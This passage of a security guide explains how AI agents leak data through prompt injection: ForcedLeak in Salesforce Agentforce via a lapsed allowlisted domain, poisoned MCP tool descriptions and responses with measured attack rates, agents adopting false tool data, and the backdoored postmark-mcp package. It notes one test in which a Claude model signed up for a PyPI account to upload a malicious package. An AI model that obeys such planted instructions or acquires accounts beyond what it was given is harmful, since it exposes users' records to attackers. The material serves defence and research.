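| npm, a registry of JavaScript packages | Software builds need packages | A published package that the attacker can read | The package and the publisher's account |
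| GitHub, a code host | The agent downloads code | A public repository or snippet | The repository and its account |
| Google Docs | Staff keep documents there | An entry in the attacker's Google Form | The form's identifier |
| Every Amazon or Microsoft cloud address under one parent domain | The agent needs one storage area or server | A storage area or server that the attacker rents | The full host name |

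The cloud addresses are the easiest to fix. Customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds can get host names under the same few parent domains. A team that needs one of these hosts may approve the whole parent domain with a wildcard, which also approves any host an attacker rents there. PromptArmor recommends approving the exact name instead, which works as long as the name stays with the same owner.

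Specifying an exact host name doesn't help with the other services, because honest users and attackers use the same one. Blocking uploads may not be enough either, because a link to a Google Form can have the answers already filled in, which puts the data in the web address. An agent that is only allowed to read pages could still send data out by opening such a link.

Checking the account worked for Cowork because files in a user's own Anthropic account stay private. On GitHub, an agent could use the victim's account and still leak data by putting it in a public repository, where the attacker can read it without supplying a key. A rule for GitHub therefore has to cover both which account the agent uses and who can see the result.

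An agent that was given no account may also be able to publish by creating one. The Record reported on a security test in which a Claude model set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. It had no account there, so it registered an address with a free email provider and signed up. The model was attacking a company it took to be fictional, not leaking a user's files, but its first upload went to a registry that many teams approve only for downloads.

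PromptArmor advises teams to approve only what an agent's work requires, and to ask whether an attacker could supply their own key or choose where submitted data goes. A programming agent will often need a host that allows either. Anthropic lists GitHub among the addresses that Claude Science, another of its products, uses to install packages. The same entry covers "git push", which uploads code, so a company that blocks GitHub at its firewall loses both the package installs and the uploads that rely on it.

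## Salesforce Agentforce and the approved domain anyone could buy

Approving an exact host name is safe only as long as its owner keeps it. In 2025, Salesforce, which makes customer relationship management (CRM) software, let one of its domain registrations lapse while its web pages still trusted that domain. Researchers at Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, bought the domain for $5. They then showed how an outsider could make Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, send customer records there, a flaw Noma named ForcedLeak.

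### A sales lead with instructions in it

Salesforce customers can put a Web-to-Lead form on their websites. Anyone can fill it in, and the answers go into the CRM database as a lead, or possible customer. In a report that Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum as *ForcedLeak*, Noma's researchers explain that they chose the description field for a prompt injection because it holds 42,000 characters, while the fields for names, company and email hold 40 to 80.

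The planted text does nothing until an employee asks Agentforce about the lead. In Noma's test, the employee asked the agent to answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent read the description and followed the instructions in it. It looked up the email addresses of the company's leads and ended its answer with an image whose web address contained them. When the employee's browser tried to display the image, it sent the addresses to Noma's server without the employee clicking anything.

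Noma partly blames weak limits on what Agentforce would discuss, pointing out that the agent also answered a question about mixing colours. But stricter limits would probably not have stopped this attack, because looking up leads' email addresses is ordinary work for a sales agent.

### Why the browser sent the request

A web page can include images from other sites. The browser requests each image from the URL given in the page. The server receives the whole URL, including any data in it, even if it doesn't return an image.

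Salesforce restricted these requests with a content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends with a page to tell the browser where the page may load content from. The browser enforces separate rules for images, scripts and other kinds of content. Salesforce says in its developer documentation that it uses such a policy to prevent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets hostile code to run in a page. In ForcedLeak, the policy instead had to stop data from leaving.

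The image rule contained 22 host entries, and one of them covered every address under my-salesforce-cms.com, the domain whose registration had lapsed. A browser compares names without checking who owns them, so it treated Noma's server as a Salesforce server. Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, quotes Noma as saying that an expired domain "retains its trusted status" under a malicious owner. The entry looked like a Salesforce name and its text had not changed, so someone reviewing the policy could easily have missed the problem, which only a check of the domain's registration would have revealed.

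Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls this a classic case of the lethal trifecta, with an image used to send the data out. In the Claude Cowork attack, code inside a virtual machine uploaded the file. Here the employee's browser sent the data when it requested the image, so a sandbox around the agent's code would not have blocked it. A team that checks only the agent's tools for ways to send data would miss this route. An offline test that records the agent's answers as plain text would also miss it, because nothing in the test tries to load the image.

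As Noma says, the theft required a way past the content security policy, but the lapsed domain may not have been the only one. The policy's image rule also had a wildcard for Amazon's cloud, so an attacker could probably have rented storage there and read the stolen data in its request logs. Noma did not report testing this. If this would have worked, regaining the domain alone would not have prevented further theft.

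### Severity, and whether anyone used it

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. On 8 September, Salesforce began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents. Noma published its findings on 25 September without saying when Salesforce regained the domain. Noma had presumably held it since the test, which would have kept criminals from buying it.

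Noma rates the severity of ForcedLeak at 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports an initial score of 9.1. These scores measure how much harm a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it, not whether anyone has exploited it. The demonstration collected only email addresses, but Noma warns that an attacker could also have taken sales forecasts and internal communications.

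No real theft is publicly known. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes the attack only as something criminals could have done. In its statement, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* prints in full, Salesforce doesn't say whether anyone exploited the flaw. In June 2025, by contrast, the company said in its *Security Advisories* that it had found no evidence of exploitation of an unrelated flaw. The omission doesn't mean that a theft took place, but customers can't treat the statement as a denial.

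Theft through the lapsed domain seems unlikely, because a thief would have had to buy the domain and give it up again before Noma bought it. Theft through a shared host such as Amazon's is harder to rule out. Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for unusual instructions. This is sensible even after the fix, since a planted lead can stay in the database until someone asks about it.

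### What the fix prevents

Salesforce closed the route Noma had used for sending data out when it regained the domain. The trusted-address rule goes further. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, a customer's administrator must approve any outside address that an agent generates or contacts, either in Salesforce's existing Trusted URLs list or in the agent's own instructions. Salesforce's standard addresses are allowed by default.

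PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* reports that Salesforce's web app replaces any address outside the approved domains with a placeholder before the page displays an agent's answer. This covers images, links and less visible elements such as page backgrounds. The browser never gets the original address, so an attacker who registered a new domain would receive no data through it.

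But the rule still approves a domain by name, without checking who owns it. If an administrator lists a supplier's domain and the supplier lets it lapse, a new owner could receive data just as Noma did. Salesforce can look after its own domains, but customers have to keep track of the ones they add. The list also applies to the whole organisation, so an address that an administrator approved years ago for an ordinary web page presumably became available to agents. Agents could lose functions if a domain was missing from the list on 8 September, which gave administrators a reason to approve domains quickly and broadly.

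Attackers can also use some of the obvious entries without buying the domain. Dataconomy (2025) names forms.google.com as an outside resource that the rule covers. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives docs.google.com as its example of an address to trust. With such an entry, the filter would let through a pre-filled link to an attacker's Google Form.

The administrator's configuration of the entry determines whether the employee then has to click. Salesforce lets administrators specify which kinds of content a page may load from a trusted address. PromptArmor recommends not allowing images unless the agent needs to display them, so that the browser doesn't contact the host automatically. The employee could still click a link, and few people would have a reason to hesitate because it leads to Google.

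An approved host can also pass data to an unapproved one. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. The page's content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing would fetch an image from any address it was given. A prompt injection made the page request an image through Bing from the attacker's server, with the title of a private email in the address. The browser contacted only Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft has patched the flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. No domain had changed hands, so checking ownership would have found nothing wrong.

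PromptArmor points out that filtering the displayed answer also doesn't restrict the agent's other tools. In August 2025, Salesforce had separately begun requiring human confirmation for standard actions such as updating a contact, creating a support case or resetting a password. It recommended that customers do the same for sensitive actions they had built themselves.

Seven months after the trusted-address rule took effect, researchers reported another way to extract data from Agentforce. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) credits Capsule Security with the discovery. The attack again began with text in a public lead form, but this time the agent emailed the data, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Salesforce patched that flaw too. The 2025 fix had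 blocked one way of sending data out, but text from strangers could still reach an agent with access to customer records.

Salesforce offers a setting that tries to detect prompt injections earlier in the attack. PromptArmor warns that the setting is still in beta and that Salesforce appears to train AI on the data of customers who turn it on. Customers would have to decide whether a filter that may miss attacks is worth this possible new use of their data. Salesforce can also mask names, email addresses and other sensitive data before they reach the model, so that a manipulated agent has less to send.

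### When to review an approved service again

A lapsed domain is a risk with any enrichment service an agent uses. Suppose a sales agent sends the name of each new lead to a small data provider, which returns the company's size and industry. The team approved the provider based on facts such as who runs it and what it does with the queries, and these can change while the agent continues to work normally.

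According to its advisories, Salesforce withdrew its approval of Drift, an app made by Salesloft, on 27 August 2025, disconnecting it after a security incident. The next day it disabled every other Salesloft integration until further notice as a precaution. Salesforce said the problem did not come from a flaw in its core platform, but its customers' data was reachable through the Drift connection.

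A security incident is a fairly obvious reason to look again. Changes of ownership and new business partners are easier to miss, and they should also reopen an approval:

| Event | What can change behind the same host name | What to check before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The domain's registration expires | A stranger can buy the name, receive queries and write the answers | Who holds the domain, and whether the agent still needs it |
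| The provider sells the service or its domain | The buyer controls the answers and may keep the queries | The buyer's identity and terms, and a fresh sample of answers |
| Another company acquires the provider | The new parent may share data across its businesses or merge systems | Who can now read the queries, and whether the old terms still apply |
| The provider adds a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data for it | Queries reach a company that the team never reviewed | What the subprocessor receives, and whether the team can object |
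| The provider or a subprocessor has a security incident | An intruder may read queries or falsify answers | Which data and access keys the intruder could reach |
| The host adds a function, such as uploads or fetching other addresses | The existing entry allows the agent to use it | Whether the function lets someone else receive data |

A contract can require the provider to announce a sale, an acquisition or a new subprocessor in advance. It helps less when a domain expires, because an owner who forgets to renew it won't send a warning. The team can automate a check of expiry dates in public registration records. These records often hide the owner's name, so the check is more likely to catch a lapse than a sale.

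Salesforce, for example, lets an administrator switch off a trusted address temporarily, so the review doesn't have to begin with a permanent removal. If the address belongs to an enrichment service, the agent can leave the company details blank while the team checks what has changed.

Teams should also look for entries that no longer receive any requests, because people usually notice a lapsed domain only when a service that uses it breaks. Salesforce probably no longer needed my-salesforce-cms.com, or someone would have noticed that it had stopped working. If so, Salesforce could have removed the entry without breaking anything, and its pages would not have trusted the domain when Noma bought it for $5.

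## Experiments with poisoned tool descriptions and responses

In the Salesforce case, a stranger reached an agent by typing into a public form. A connected service can reach an agent with every answer it sends, and the team that approved the service can't read those answers in advance. In 2026, researchers ran several experiments to measure how agents respond to false or hostile text from a service.

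### False data, injected answers and poisoned descriptions

Suppose the triage agent from the first section queries a reputation service about a suspicious file, and the service falsely reports that the file is harmless. The report contains no instructions. The agent accepts the report and closes the case, which would be correct if the file were harmless.

The report could instead contain a prompt injection, such as a comment telling any AI system that reads it to close all related cases. Anyone with an account that can post to the service could write this comment, even without controlling the service.

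An MCP server can also mislead an agent by hiding instructions in a tool description, which reaches the model even if the agent never calls the tool. Researchers call this tool poisoning.

Shen and colleagues put poisoned descriptions and injected responses in separate categories because the two need different defenses. A team can read a description before approving it and reject later changes if it notices them. Each response is new, so the team has to check it on arrival or limit what the agent can do after reading it. The attacks also differ. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that injections written for tool responses mostly fail when an attacker moves them into descriptions.

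### How one server's text can misuse another server's tool

MCP gives each server its own connection, but the descriptions from all of them end up in the same context. Suppose the team adds an MCP server that converts timestamps and has no access to the team's cases. Its description could still include an instruction to call the case-management tool first, and a model that follows it will make the call. The case-management server then receives a valid request with the team's own permissions and cannot detect that a third party's text prompted the request.

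*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack called tool shadowing, in which a malicious server offers a tool with the same name as a legitimate one. The client may then call the wrong tool because the name doesn't show which server it belongs to.

A team that reviews servers one at a time can easily miss cross-server misuse, so it has reason to recheck what the existing servers can do whenever it adds a new one. The logs may be of little use afterwards, since they can contain a call to the legitimate server and none to the malicious one.

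### Implicit tool poisoning

Li and colleagues studied what they call implicit tool poisoning, in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. They automated the search for effective descriptions. One language model drafts a description, another acts as the agent under attack, and a third judges whether the description looks malicious. The results guide the next draft.

They tested the descriptions on 548 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark built from 45 real MCP servers and 353 tools. They used nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, making 12 settings. An attack succeeded if the agent called the legitimate tool that the attacker had chosen, such as a tool that writes files when the user had only asked to read a file.

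The success rate ranged from 7.4% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 84.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. MCPTox's handwritten descriptions had achieved 4.3% and 48.2% on the same two models. The automated search raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points in eight of the 12 settings.

Reasoning made the Qwen models more vulnerable, raising the attack success rate for Qwen3-32B from 28.8% to 69.9%. When reasoning was off, the model more often ignored the poisoned description and used the tool that the user's request called for. A low rate can therefore mean that a model makes little use of tool descriptions, which is not a dependable defense.

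The automated descriptions were also harder to detect. When the scanner AI-Infra-Guard used o1-mini as its judge, it flagged 17% of the handwritten descriptions but only 1% of the automated ones. A second detector flagged 77% of the handwritten descriptions and 31% of the automated ones.

The 84.2% figure is weak evidence about current agents because it comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. The study also ran each setting once and did not measure whether the agent completed the user's task. The comparison with handwritten attacks is still useful. A team that tests its agent on a fixed list of poisoned descriptions will probably underestimate the risk from an attacker who keeps revising the wording.

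### Poisoned tools on web pages

WebMCP lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser, so that the agent doesn't have to find and click buttons. Many sites load scripts from other companies, for advertising or analytics. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assumed that an attacker controls one of these scripts and uses it to add or replace tools while the agent is working.

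The experiments tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, completing a purchase and updating a graphics driver. The reported rates correspond to 40 runs per model for each attack. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server, a stricter test than the one in the implicit poisoning study.

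In one attack, the description presented the malicious tool as a required step in the task. The attack succeeded in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4, 62% with Gemini and 38% with Claude, an average of 59%. The agents still completed the user's task 81% of the time, the same rate as when the extra tool had a neutral name and description and no agent called it. A user who checked only the result would therefore have had little reason to suspect the theft.

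Replacing a legitimate tool with a malicious one of the same name worked in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the timing. The agents completed only 17% or 18% of the tasks under this attack, because the malicious tool didn't return what the next step needed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could fix this by returning a convincing result.

Tools can also carry a label declaring them read-only. In a smaller test, this label alone led the agents to call the malicious tool 87% of the time. In the full set of tasks, with a different tool name, a similar attack succeeded only 6% of the time. The difference suggests that the tool's name and the task matter a great deal, so neither number is a good general estimate of the label's effect.

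The researchers then tried two defences. One rejected any tool that reused an existing name but came from a different source. The other limited which data fields a third party's tool could receive. Together, the defences reduced the success rate of all five main attacks to zero, while task completion stayed about the same. They did not make the models harder to mislead. The agents still called the targeted tool in most attempts, but the software around the models kept any data from reaching the attacker.

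The researchers tested these defences only against attacks they had already built, and an attacker who knew the rules might find a permitted field to misuse. The experiment also used a software imitation of WebMCP instead of Chrome's own version.

### How well current models resist

Shaikh and Montaruli (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026) tested 18 models in late July 2026, including several recent ones. They ran each model in up to 12 configurations: a direct connection to a model API and 11 agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building the agent loop. They connected each agent to a legitimate MCP server, which provided file and web tools, and to a malicious server. They planted a secret in a folder and used a separate server to record any requests sent to the attacker's address.

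With 45 attack scenarios, this gave 9,720 combinations. Leaving out errors and unsupported combinations, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The rates for individual models varied much more:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
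| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent's tool call contained the attacker's address or the secret, if the agent read a planted file, or if the attacker's server received a request. The secret verifiably reached that server in only 255 combinations, just under 3% of those with a valid result. This figure probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call without sending anything further. A real attacker's server could have kept whatever the call contained.

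Claude Fable 5's rate excludes dozens of runs that the provider's content filter blocked before the model produced any output. The researchers treated these as errors. Counting them as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%. That seems too harsh, since a blocked run leaks nothing, but it also does no work for the user.

The newest Claude models did much better than the previous generation, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2 (43.7% against 21.6%), so a team can't assume that an upgrade will make its agent safer. The team also can't rely on a model's own warnings. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the attacker's call.

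None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions. One framework, Pydantic AI, had a lower rate of 16.6% because it rejects duplicate tool names, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the nine only recommended another tool from the same server, which is normal for a description.

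The researchers sent five reports to four organisations responsible for frameworks or MCP software, and all four declined to treat the behaviour as a flaw. LangChain replied that its library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them. Microsoft said that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. That assumption is reasonable for a server that a company wrote itself, but not for one that an employee found in a public registry, which the team has to check because the framework does not.

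### Which rates can be compared

DeepSeek-R1 appears in two of these studies. Li and colleagues' attacks succeeded against it 66.7% of the time, while Shaikh and Montaruli's succeeded 3.6% of the time. The versions may have differed, but so did nearly everything else:

| Study | Models | What counted as success | Range across models | User's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Nine older models in 12 settings | The agent calls the legitimate tool the attacker chose | 7.4–84.2% | Not measured |
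| Lee and colleagues, required-step attack | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The agent calls the malicious tool and data reaches the attacker | 38–78% | Completed in 81% of runs |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 models, several of them recent | The agent makes a call that serves the attacker, or contacts the attacker's server | 0.4–49.7% | Not measured |

Comparisons within one study are fairly safe because the models faced the same attacks and the same definition of success. This applies to the automated and handwritten descriptions and to the 18 models tested in July. Claude Opus 4.6's 38% and Opus 4.8's 1.5% come from tests with different attacks, tasks and tools, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic nearly solved the problem between versions.

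The July scenarios also came from published techniques and used the same wording for every model. As Shaikh and Montaruli point out, a developer could have trained a model on similar examples, so the low rates may not hold against attacks written for a particular model. In Anthropic's benchmark of Opus 4.7, described earlier in connection with Cowork, attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker could adapt over many attempts. That benchmark did not test poisoned MCP descriptions, so it can't be used to correct the July figures, but its results suggest that a single fixed attempt understates the risk.

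A model that often fails to call tools correctly looks resistant to attack unless the test also measures its ordinary performance. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) avoids part of this problem by recording, for each test, whether the attack had its intended effect on the test system, such as creating a file, and whether the agent fulfilled the user's request. A team that tests its own agent should record both results, first with unpoisoned tools and then with poisoned ones.

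Defences can also lower the attack success rate. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested a set of MCP protections on 847 scenarios and reduced the average rate from 53.7% to 12.4%.

### The risk from repeated exposure

Even a low success rate can matter for an agent that reads outside text all day. If a poisoned response succeeds with probability 1%, the agent resists it with probability 0.99. For 100 independent poisoned responses, the probability that at least one succeeds is

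1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634, or about 63%.

At Claude Fable 5's measured attack success rate of 0.4%, the chance that at least one of 100 poisoned responses succeeds would be about 33%, assuming the attempts are independent. An agent that rarely encounters poisoned responses might take years to receive 100 of them.

The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose a service returns the same poisoned report 100 times, and there is a 1% chance that the model always obeys it and a 99% chance that the model never does. The total risk is then only 1%, because the later exposures add no risk. At the other extreme, an attacker might have 100 different attacks, exactly one of which works on any given agent. Each attack still has a 1% chance of working, but an attacker who tries them all is certain to succeed.

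The July tests suggest that most attacks either work reliably on a particular agent or fail reliably, so repeated attempts with the same text are far from independent. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the whole experiment twice, and 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result both times. If every combination had had an independent 22.9% chance of success in each run, the two runs would have agreed only about 65% of the time.

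Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7 weakly support the same conclusion. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 9.5% of the time, more than the 5–6% that Anthropic measured even with an adapting attacker. But the difference may come entirely from rounding in the single-attempt figure, since a true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.8%.

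Adaptation, however, increases the risk. An attacker who can see which attempts failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success doesn't stay at 1%. A public service may provide this feedback by showing how an agent responded to a planted comment, but an attacker learns little from planting a record in a company's private database.

The 63% figure is more useful to a team as a warning that "99% resistant" does not mean "safe" than as a forecast. Testing many different attacks several times each would give a better estimate, because it would show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few wordings.

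### False data without instructions

Filters for prompt injection look for instructions to the model, so they can't detect a false employee count or a report that a malicious file is safe. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) studies this kind of error, where the tool call succeeds and the answer is relevant and correctly formatted, but the information is wrong. Such errors can also occur without an attacker, for example through an outdated summary or a unit conversion mistake. To catch them, a filter would need to know the correct answer, which is what the team uses the service to get.

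Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents accept such answers. They gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a real web search tool, then rewrote the search results to contain a plausible wrong answer. For a question about Germany's chancellor, for instance, the results might name a former one. The agents repeated the false answer 68.0% of the time.

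Some of this is unavoidable, because people give agents search tools to find information the model lacks. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions a model had answered correctly without searching, and the false results still replaced the correct answer 56.4% of the time. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer after a corrupted search.

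GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did somewhat better on a subset of the questions. They repeated the false answer about half the time, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they could otherwise answer correctly. Opus 4.8 was also among the most resistant models in the July tests of poisoned tools. The two rates measure different things, but they show that a model can be good at refusing hostile instructions and still accept a false report.

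When the agents adopted a false result from a search or a calculation, they warned the user in only 4.2% of their final answers, and one model accounted for most of those warnings. In the calculation tests, two Qwen models noted a conflict while reasoning in 88% to 96% of the runs where they went on to report the wrong number.

Instructions to be careful helped only a little. On six of the models, telling the agent to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced adoption of false search answers from 75.4% to 70.0%. Telling it to compare results with its own knowledge reduced adoption to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when the search results were correct. Labelling the corrupted results as unreliable reduced adoption to 70.3%. Yang and colleagues also tried several kinds of further training, but none solved the problem.

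Enrichment data may be a harder case than these general questions. The agents were more likely to accept false answers about facts that change quickly, and a company's size, a domain's owner and a new file's reputation can all change. The model often has no earlier knowledge to check such data against.

### Demonstrations and real cases

Yang and colleagues inserted the false answers themselves, so their experiment measures how agents react to planted data, not how often anyone plants it. The experiment does not show whether attackers have already misled agents through threat-intelligence, web-search or company-data services.

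There is some evidence of hostile instructions outside the laboratory, but it is hard to judge. Shen and colleagues cite user reports of poisoned tool descriptions in two public MCP registries, Smithery and Glama. The reports suggest that someone has attempted the attack, but not that any agent obeyed. Wang and colleagues call a malicious WhatsApp tool, disclosed by the security company Invariant Labs, a "notable real-world example". They describe how it could send a user's chat history to an attacker's phone number, but name no victim. The attack may have been a researcher's demonstration on real software, as the Cowork and Salesforce cases were.

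### What cross-checking can do

A second source can expose a false answer if it got its information independently. Suppose three services each give the right verdict on a file 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The probability that at least two of them are right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

The majority is then wrong less than 3% of the time, compared with 10% for a single service. But if all three copy their verdict from the same supplier, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes the mistake look more credible.

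This calculation rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which Maloyan discusses for groups of language models that vote. The theorem assumes that voters make independent errors and that each is right more than half the time. Outside services may meet neither condition when someone is deceiving them. An attacker who publishes the same false company profile on several websites can fool every service that collects data from those sites. Most services may have no information about new malware, so the only one that gives an answer could be wrong.

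Asking the same service again is even less useful, which may partly explain why the instruction to verify had so little effect in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Each question there had one fixed false answer, and further searches went through the same tool. The triage team would do better to compare the reputation report with something the service doesn't control, such as the results of running the file in the team's own lab.

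Ordinary code can make some of these comparisons more reliably than the model. If two providers give different sizes for a company, a program can detect the difference and leave the field blank or send the record to a person, without having to determine which figure is right. A persuasive comment in one of the records can't affect the comparison. This works for numbers, dates and fixed categories, but less well for written reports.

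Querying each additional source also reveals to its operator what the team is investigating, and the response may itself contain a prompt injection. For a routine sales lead, a wrong company size may do less harm than the extra disclosure. A verdict that would close a malware case is probably worth checking against a second source, preferably one inside the lab.

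## The postmark-mcp package that turned malicious after clean releases

In September 2025, someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on the npm registry, where anyone could install it. It let an agent send email through Postmark, a service that delivers email for other companies' software. Earlier releases were clean, but from version 1.0.16 the package also sent its author a hidden copy of outgoing emails. The security company Koi, which discovered the copying, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world.

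Postmark had published the code for its own MCP server of the same name on GitHub, but not on npm. According to Koi, a software engineer in Paris copied that code and uploaded it to npm. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces version 1.0.18, which still named Jabal Torres as its author. Torres works at Postmark and created the real project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. A developer who searched npm for Postmark's connector would have found a working package with the expected name and listed author.

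### What the model and the user could see

To send an email with this package, the model supplies a recipient, a subject and a body, and can add details such as attachments. The tool has no field for a blind copy (BCC), which the other recipients can't see. The malicious line added a BCC after the model had called the tool, while the server was preparing the message for Postmark. The server then returned a success message with the email's ID, recipient and subject, which were all accurate and gave the model no sign of the extra copy.

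A user who checked every call before approving it would have seen the same harmless inputs. An allowlist wouldn't have helped either, because the server sent its request to Postmark's API, which it needed for its normal work, and Postmark delivered the copy. Snyk advised users to block the author's domain at their network boundary, but this would not have stopped the copies, because the user's machine never had to contact that domain. Koi, Snyk and Postmark told users to check their email logs, where the copies could show up.

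The malicious code contains no instruction to the model, and Snyk calls it a code backdoor. An agent would have sent just as many copies even if its model resisted every prompt injection. Some accounts nevertheless describe the incident as an attack on the model. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the new line told agents to add the copy, and Chu presents the incident as a case of tool poisoning.

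Koi says the package copied "every email", which is slightly too broad. A second tool sends emails based on templates, and in the code that Snyk published, that tool adds no hidden copy. Companies often use templates for password resets and invoices, two of Koi's examples of what the package's author could have read.

### Fifteen versions in two days

Postmark says the attacker "built trust over 15 versions". Koi describes a tool that developers recommended to their teams, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns. The dates don't support such a long history. The author uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, according to The Hacker News. Snyk also dates the first upload to 15 September, and puts version 1.0.18 on the 17th. The clean period therefore lasted about two days. (The numbers from 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 would make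 sixteen releases, but the author may have skipped one.)

By 25 September the package was gone from npm, so people could download the malicious versions for about eight days. Chu writes that the copying continued "over an extended period", which is true only for users who kept the package installed.

The developer probably planned the backdoor from the start, having uploaded a copy of a company's connector under the company's own product name and added the backdoor two days later. Koi wonders whether an honest developer had money trouble or received a tempting offer, which is also possible.

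Koi's estimate of the damage, which it calls a guess, is 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that 20% of them were in active use, each at a different organisation:

1,500 × 0.2 = 300 organisations.

It then assumes that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day through the package:

300 × 10 = 3,000 and 300 × 50 = 15,000.

The download count is the only measured figure in the estimate. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, so the 1,500 "weekly" downloads were nearly all the package ever had. Downloads also include repeat installs by the same developer and copies made by mirrors, security scanners and automated builds. These could account for much of the total, since the package's author released up to 19 versions in three days. If 2% of the downloads were in active use instead of 20%, the same calculation gives 300 to 1,500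 emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine applies the 20% to 15,000 users and still arrives at 300 organisations, so the 15,000 is presumably a misprint.

The number of emails the backdoor copied is unknown, and neither Koi nor Snyk names an organisation that lost any. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a security listing for version 1.0.18, shows no public package that depended on it. This is weak evidence of limited use, because people usually run an MCP server directly rather than through another package.

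Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. It also said its own API remained secure. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. Koi contacted the package's author, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but existing copies kept running. On 26 September, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, listed every version from 1.0.16 onward as malicious.

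Postmark has since published its official server on npm as @activecampaign/postmark-mcp. ActiveCampaign, which owns Postmark, controls who can publish under the @activecampaign prefix, so an impostor would have to use a visibly different name.

### Rug pulls in local packages and remote servers

A rug pull on a local package arrives as an update, sometimes without the user choosing to install it. If the agent's configuration names a package without a version, the machine may fetch the newest release when the agent starts. But anyone can then compare the new code with the old. Koi says its software flagged postmark-mcp because the package's behaviour changed in version 1.0.16.

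With a remote server, customers can't make this comparison. The owner could even run the altered program for one customer and the original for everyone else, including researchers.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. Of those, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network addresses, and 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. The 40.6% figure overstates the risk, because simply rewording a description counts as a silent change.

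A more worrying group of 370 servers, or 4.2%, kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor an agent can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and MCP does not notify users who have already installed the server of the change.

At least half of the servers that changed did so within a day of their first release, so a careful review at installation could be out of date almost immediately. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions or what a server's code does, so these figures leave out the changes that matter most to an agent. A release like postmark-mcp 1.0.16 could appear in the registry as only a new version number.

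### Pinning, hashes, signatures and renewed approval

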